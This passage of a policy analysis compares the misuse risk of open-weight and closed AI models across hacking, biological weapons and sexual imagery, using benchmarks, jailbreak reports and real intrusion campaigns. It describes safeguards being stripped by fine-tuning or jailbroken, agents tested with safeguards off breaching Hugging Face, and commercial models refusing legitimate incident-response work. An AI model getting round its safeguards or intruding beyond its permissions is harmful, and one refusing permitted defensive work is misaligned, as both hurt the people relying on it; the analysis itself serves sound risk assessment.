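A model without refusals can still be too weak to complete an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 finished none of a set of long simulated attacks, though it often completed the first stages. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular later tested the official version of GLM-5.3 and met no refusals. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers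 say* (2026). GLM-5.2 had already been willing to build exploits in CAISI's test, so the main change between the two models was probably in ability, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

### Separating weak safeguards from openness

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 and American models | The requests | Model, developer, country, openness and filters |
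| SaferAI: GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 | The tasks, and access through an interface | Model and developer |
| Anthropic: GLM-5.3 and Claude | The attacks | Model, developer, openness and filters |
| Anthropic: GLM-5.3 with and without refusals | The model's training before the alteration | Refusals |

Only Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with an altered copy of the model comes close to isolating the effect of removing refusals, which having the weights allows. No provider monitored either version, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing that monitoring.

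In CAISI's safeguard tests, every open model was Chinese and every closed model was American, so the results alone can't show which difference mattered. Tests by FAR.AI help to separate the two. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. But FAR.AI also easily broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5, which is closed and American, while the open Qwen3.5 models resisted prompt-based attacks well. The developer's effort again seems to matter more than openness.

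Openness could still reduce the effort developers put into safeguards, since a developer that expects people to remove its model's refusals has less reason to train good ones. Comparing open and closed versions of the same model would not detect this effect. Nobody seems to have tested for it, though OpenAI did train gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic's figures can give a rough idea of how the two causes combine. The technique that worked 64% of the time needs only a prompt, so Z.ai's customers could use it without the weights. Suppose that in the worked example, Z.ai's interface gives usable help to 64% of novices and 92% of skilled actors, and an altered copy gives usable help to everyone. Suppose also that Z.ai monitors its customers as effectively as the provider in the example does. Expected harm is then 0.96 under closed access and 2.00 with open weights.

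| Source of the added risk | Expected harm |
| --- | --- |
| Removing refusals alone | 0.24 |
| Losing monitoring alone | 0.60 |
| Only when both happen | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.04 |

If the closed safeguards stopped everyone, as Claude's stopped every attack in Anthropic's test, publishing the same weights would add 2.00 instead of 1.04, even though the open release is equally harmful in both cases. These totals count any participation in a simulated attack as usable help, which overstates the help an attacker would get, and the monitoring figures are invented. Still, they suggest that for a poorly protected model, most of the added risk may come from losing the monitoring, which none of these studies measured.

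Fasano and colleagues blame GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" for significantly increasing the hacking ability available to malicious actors. The criticism is reasonable for people who use the model through a host or download it without altering it, because stronger refusals would have stopped more of them. It doesn't apply to a team prepared to spend $4,400, which could probably have removed stronger refusals too. For that team, the decision to publish the weights mattered more than the strength of the safeguards.

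Using the same attacks on both models also doesn't mean that attackers made an equal effort against both. Someone who failed against Claude would probably try another technique, and the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested usually got past Anthropic's biology classifier. Anthropic's result of zero therefore applies only to simple attacks. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claims to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputes this, saying that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only public information.

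A fairer test would give each attacker the same budget, perhaps the $4,400 it cost to alter GLM-5.3, and let them choose how to spend it on each model. It would also let the closed model's provider detect and ban attackers during the test, because a jailbreak that works for an hour is less useful than an altered copy that works indefinitely.

Researchers could already run a version of the ideal experiment with GLM-5.3, because Z.ai sells access to it and anyone can download the weights. They could have matched groups attempt the same simulated attacks, then record who succeeded and whether Z.ai noticed its customers' misuse. This would measure the added risk for a model whose refusals are fairly easy to get past. Measuring it for a model as well protected as Fable 5 would require Anthropic to provide the weights for the test.

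## How the difference varies by kind of harm

Even a perfect test of GLM-5.3 on simulated hacking would measure the added risk for hacking only. The answer could be quite different for biological weapons or abusive images, because closed safeguards work better against some harms than others and attackers face different obstacles. Four questions explain most of the variation:

- Can a filter tell harmful requests from legitimate ones? If it can, closed access stops attackers at little cost to anyone else, and publishing the weights gives up a lot.
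- Is one success enough to do great harm? If so, a provider that catches the attacker afterwards has caught him too late.
- Is the attacker's main obstacle something a model can supply, such as knowledge, or something it can't, such as a laboratory?
- Which of the abilities that come with the weights matters most?

### Language models and biological weapons

Filters work fairly well in biology. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and most who need it work for universities, companies or governments that a provider can check. A broad filter therefore inconveniences the public less than it would in programming, though it can be a real nuisance for biologists.

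People who download a model don't face those filters, and open models will discuss weapons once their refusals fail. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then produced a plan for a biological attack, among other things. The Irish Times describes altered models responding to prompts about biological weapons. Neither report shows that the models' answers would work.

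Anyone following such a plan also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can turn away suspicious customers whichever model advised them. These obstacles lower the chance of success ($s$ in the accounting formula) under both kinds of access, which makes the added risk smaller but doesn't remove it.

A small chance of success can still matter a great deal when each success would kill many people. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year would try to cause a pandemic with a model's help. Under closed access, 5 of them get usable help and the provider stops half of those. With open weights, 80 get usable help and no provider can stop them. If 1 in 10,000 of those who carry on succeeds, and each success kills a million people, expected deaths are 250 a year under closed access and 8,000 with open weights, a difference of 7,750. If harder laboratory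 work cut the chance of success to 1 in 100,000, open weights would still add 775 expected deaths a year.

With the same figures, the chance of an attack in any one year is 0.8% even with open weights, so the chance of no attack in ten years is about 92%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that publishing the weights had been safe.

The people who would gain most from an open model probably fall between complete novices and experts. A novice needs more than written advice, and an expert may need little of it. Someone with laboratory training but no experience of dangerous pathogens could gain more. The scientists in Anthropic's 2026 disclosure, for example, already had laboratories. Someone with this background would probably need help over weeks or months, which is the kind of use a closed provider has the best chance of noticing.

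Sources disagree about how much fine-tuning would add. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, warns that training an open model on virology protocols can make it "dramatically more capable" in dangerous areas. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss doesn't support so strong a claim, because most of the gain in that study came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Fine-tuning can add more when a developer has left biology out of the training data, though even long retraining didn't bring the *Deep Ignorance* models up to the level of an unfiltered one. For today's language models, the loss of refusals and monitoring probably adds more risk than any new knowledge from fine-tuning.

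### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. A researcher enters a sequence and gets a prediction about it, or a new sequence with a desired property. Users don't ask these models for help in plain language, so the models have no refusals to remove.

A host could still screen the sequences that users enter and receive, but academic groups often publish the weights. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only about 3% of the several hundred biological models it surveyed had any safeguards. Many of these models have never been offered through closed access, so $H_{closed}$ is hypothetical for them.

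The main safeguard for biological models has been to leave dangerous data out of training, and fine-tuning seems to undo this more easily than it undoes safeguards in language models. Fine-tuning took few resources to restore the abilities that Maiwald and colleagues' protein models had lost. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning it on human viruses also improved its performance on viral sequences outside the training set. An attacker may therefore not need every sequence the developer removed.

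The contrast with language models probably comes from how available the data is. Public databases hold viral sequences in a standard format, while nobody has gathered the practical know-how of weapons-making in one place. An attacker may therefore be able to simply download the data filtered out of a protein model's training set, whereas collecting what was filtered out of a language model's would be hard.

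Far fewer people could exploit the result, though. Making a working organism from a designed sequence takes a skilled team, and such a team might not need the published weights. The added risk comes mainly from fine-tuning by skilled actors, and its size is almost unknown. The risk would grow if general AI agents learned to operate these tools for novices.

### Hacking and the defenders whom filters block

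Filters work least well against hacking, because a security team investigating an attack handles the same commands and code as the attacker. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes an intrusion of about four days by OpenAI's agents, which were being tested with their safeguards switched off.

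Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Commercial models "refused a large part of that work", and Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says this would usually take.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Saxe had already argued that defenders should get the best models even if attackers sometimes get them too, because only AI can give defenders enough extra labour to catch up on years of neglected repairs.

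GLM-5.2 did the work for Hugging Face without refusing. A hosted copy would probably have done the same, since SaferAI met no refusals when it tested the model through Z.ai's interface. But open weights also let Hugging Face run the model in-house, so no stolen credentials or attack data left the company, which ordinary closed access can't offer. Hugging Face writes that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before they need it.

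The attacking models were closed and still inside the company that made them, so the attack is not evidence about misuse of open weights.

### Vetted access for defenders

Closed providers have tried to solve the refusal problem by checking who their customers are and loosening the filters for those who pass. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced an expansion of this kind of access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Approved users are refused less often when they look for flaws, analyse malware or check that a repair works. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, methods of avoiding detection, and attacks on other people's systems.

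In August, OpenAI extended access to security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The firms use one service, Daybreak Blue, for general defence and another, Daybreak Red, for closely supervised work such as penetration tests, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission. Clients receive the firms' findings but don't get access to the model.

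Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Organisations, normally up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
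| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, normally up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

A two-day response to an application is quick, but too slow to help much during a break-in. If Hugging Face had applied under these rules when the intrusion began, the attack could have been half over before Anthropic replied. Vetted access therefore mostly helps those who apply in advance. Even approved users may have requests for permitted work refused.

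Confidentiality also remains a problem. Anthropic requires programme participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Until then, a company whose logs contain stolen passwords has good reason to prefer a private model.

These programmes change the added risk by changing $H_{closed}$. If they give defenders most of what an open model would, closed access becomes safer and the defensive case for publishing the weights gets weaker. But an impostor who passes the checks, or steals a vetted account, gets a powerful model with looser filters. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company has published how often unsuitable people get through, or how many genuine defenders it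 turns away.

### Real attacks with open models

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 were demonstrations in simulated networks, and evidence of actual crimes was slower to appear. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals wanted to run their own models, mainly to avoid bans and moderation, but were disappointed by the results. Forum members quoted costs of $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

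GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Axios soon reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily its safeguards failed. By autumn, researchers had documented several real campaigns that relied on open models. The clearest example is in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

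Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that one person or a small team used Cairn, a free program that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Thirteen operations ran on GLM-5.2 and twelve on two versions of DeepSeek V4, and none of the models refused. At an American teachers' union, the program logged access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign was connected to Chinese intelligence gathering.

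iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a broader campaign that began on 17 October. The attackers used ARTEX, another free program of this kind, mainly with DeepSeek. The security company Deepwatch reports a third campaign that combined DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Unit 42 has also described a lone operator who gave DeepSeek instructions over the messaging app Telegram.

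| Campaign | Known result | What people contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cairn, August and September 2026 | At least 19 organisations targeted, 10 breached | Targets, goals, and in one case shared passwords collected beforehand |
| ARTEX, October 2026 | Over 200 targeted, confirmed activity inside 9 | Continuing instructions in Mandarin |
| DeepSeek with Claude Code | Attacks on systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | Not clear |
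| Lone operator | Some confirmed impact | The break-ins that had this impact |

These crimes are weaker evidence about open weights than they first appear, because the attackers may have used the models through hosts, which can control access. Help Net Security doesn't say where the Cairn models ran. iTnews says the ARTEX attackers also used "a second commercial model", which sounds like a hosted service. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that the lone operator accidentally exposed a collection of access keys, though some may have been for other tools. If the attackers were customers of DeepSeek or Z.ai, keeping the weights private would not by itself have stopped them. The companies could have monitored and banned them, but apparently didn't do so in time.

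The attackers' choice of models is more informative. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its users chose DeepSeek. The lone operator had only ten exchanges with Claude Code, mostly to check that it connected. In 2025, by contrast, the espionage group GTG-1002 did most of its work with Claude. Attackers may now prefer open models because the models refuse fewer requests or because the attackers expect less monitoring.

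Price is another possible reason. ARTEX used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, which would cost $16.66 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the hosted prices in AISI's tests. Two hundred intrusions of that size would cost $3,332 with DeepSeek and about $238,000 with Claude. A closed model could be just as cheap, so this saving isn't part of the added risk unless publishing the weights keeps the price low.

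The campaigns mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as poor passwords and outdated software. Unit 42 thinks AI increased the number of targets rather than the sophistication of the attacks. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Deccan Chronicle, similarly reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes or separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the ARTEX campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and told iTnews that nobody has yet shown hacking without any human involvement.

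In hacking, a spy may need only one success, while a criminal gang usually needs many. Lack of skill is often the obstacle, and a model can supply much of that skill. Most of the added risk probably comes from the loss of monitoring when the closed version would have answered anyway. The loss of refusals also adds risk when the provider has strong filters and vets its customers.

### Sexual images made on private machines

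A provider can block sexual images of children without harming any legitimate customer, which is harder to do with misuse in biology or hacking. Sexual images of adults are harder to judge because a filter can't detect whether the person consented, but a provider can still block requests to undress people in uploaded photographs.

Making such an image doesn't require a laboratory or a break-in. Making it is already the harm, or the start of it, so nearly everyone with a working tool succeeds. Expected harm therefore depends mostly on how many people have the tool and how many images they make.

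The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF identified openly published image models, chiefly Stable Diffusion, as the main tools. It warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

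Fine-tuning lets offenders target particular victims. In 2024, the IWF reported that offenders were training models on pictures of known abuse victims to create new images of them. One freely downloadable model depicted a woman, by then in her twenties, whom police had rescued as a child. A closed provider that saw such training data could refuse it and report the customer.

Offenders who get caught are often found through something other than their use of the model. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man whom they accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators learned of him after Instagram reported his account for sending such images. If he had kept the images on his own computer, his use of the model would not have alerted them.

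The evidence about adults is similar. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for image models, each designed to depict one real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. These counts include add-ons that people used for harmless pictures or never used, but many of the makers said they intended them for sexual images.

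Civitai, the site that hosted many of these add-ons, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. The ban probably reduced casual use, but it didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Leaving sexual images out of the training data has also had limited success. Stability AI filtered them more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but many users stayed with an earlier version. Fine-tuning can restore what the developer left out, and suitable pictures of adults are much easier to find than data on weapons.

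In the Financial Times test, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, The Irish Times reports. Journalists and a safety company ran the test as a demonstration, and it doesn't show how often people use open models this way.

### Grok and the harm a closed service can do

The Grok scandal casts doubt on the view that open weights are the main problem. Grok is a closed service run by xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women and girls in photographs, and it often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

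These figures aren't comparable with the IWF's, because the IWF counted illegal images on one forum, while the campaign group used a broader definition that included people in revealing clothing. Still, the Grok episode would be large after any plausible correction. A closed service with weak safeguards can cause enormous harm, and in this case its convenience added to the harm. Users didn't have to install anything, and X supplied the victims' photographs and an audience. Publishing the same model's weights would have given the tool to fewer people than X did.

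But X could change the service for everyone at once. On 9 January 2026, it restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in tests some weeks later. X acted only after a public outcry, which is a good reason not to assume that providers will use the control they have.

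The effect of publishing the weights would therefore depend on the period measured. Suppose a hosted service causes 100 units of harm in its first month and, after a partial repair, 5 units in each later month. Suppose also that private copies would add 10 units every month. Publication would then raise harm by 10% in the first month and triple it in each of the next eleven. Over the year, harm would rise from 155 to 275 units.

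The severity of the material may also differ. In January 2026, the IWF found sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The images fell into the least severe of the three categories in British law. One user had then used a different AI tool to make material in the most severe category. This is only one case, but it fits the IWF's earlier finding that people seeking the worst material rely on tools without a provider. It also shows how the harms from closed and uncontrolled tools can combine.

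Sexual images can cause harm on a huge scale even when the model that makes them is closed. Open weights seem to matter most for images of children and targeted images of one person. A responsible provider would block nearly all requests for these, but an offender who has the weights can privately fine-tune the model to produce exactly what he wants.

### The domains compared

The sizes in the table are judgements based on uneven evidence. They compare publication with closed access to the same model from a provider that makes a reasonable effort to prevent misuse. "Large" means publication would probably multiply the harm, and "small" means it would add a modest fraction to it. Most of the entries would be smaller if the comparison were with a provider as careless as xAI was in early January 2026. The row for fraud and influence is based on the earlier evidence that attackers already reach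 a large scale with closed models and that producing text is often not their main constraint.

| Kind of harm | Likely added risk | Ability that drives it | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons, language models | Low probability of an attack, but potentially large in expected harm as models improve | Removing refusals, together with unobserved use | Weak: knowledge tests and demonstrations, no known attack |
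| Biological weapons, specialised models | Unknown, probably small while only experts can use them | Fine-tuning | Weak: a few experiments on restoring filtered data |
| Hacking | Moderate, and large if the closed version has strong filters and vetted access | Unobserved use, then removing refusals | Moderate: confirmed attacks with open models, but often unclear who hosted them |
| Sexual images of children | Large | Fine-tuning, together with unobserved use | Fairly strong on actual use, though nobody has compared the same model both ways |
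| Sexual images of adults without consent | Moderate to large | Fine-tuning and the sharing of altered models | Fairly strong on availability, weaker on use |
| Fraud and influence | Small | Avoiding bans, more than extra volume | Moderate: many documented cases, mostly with closed models |
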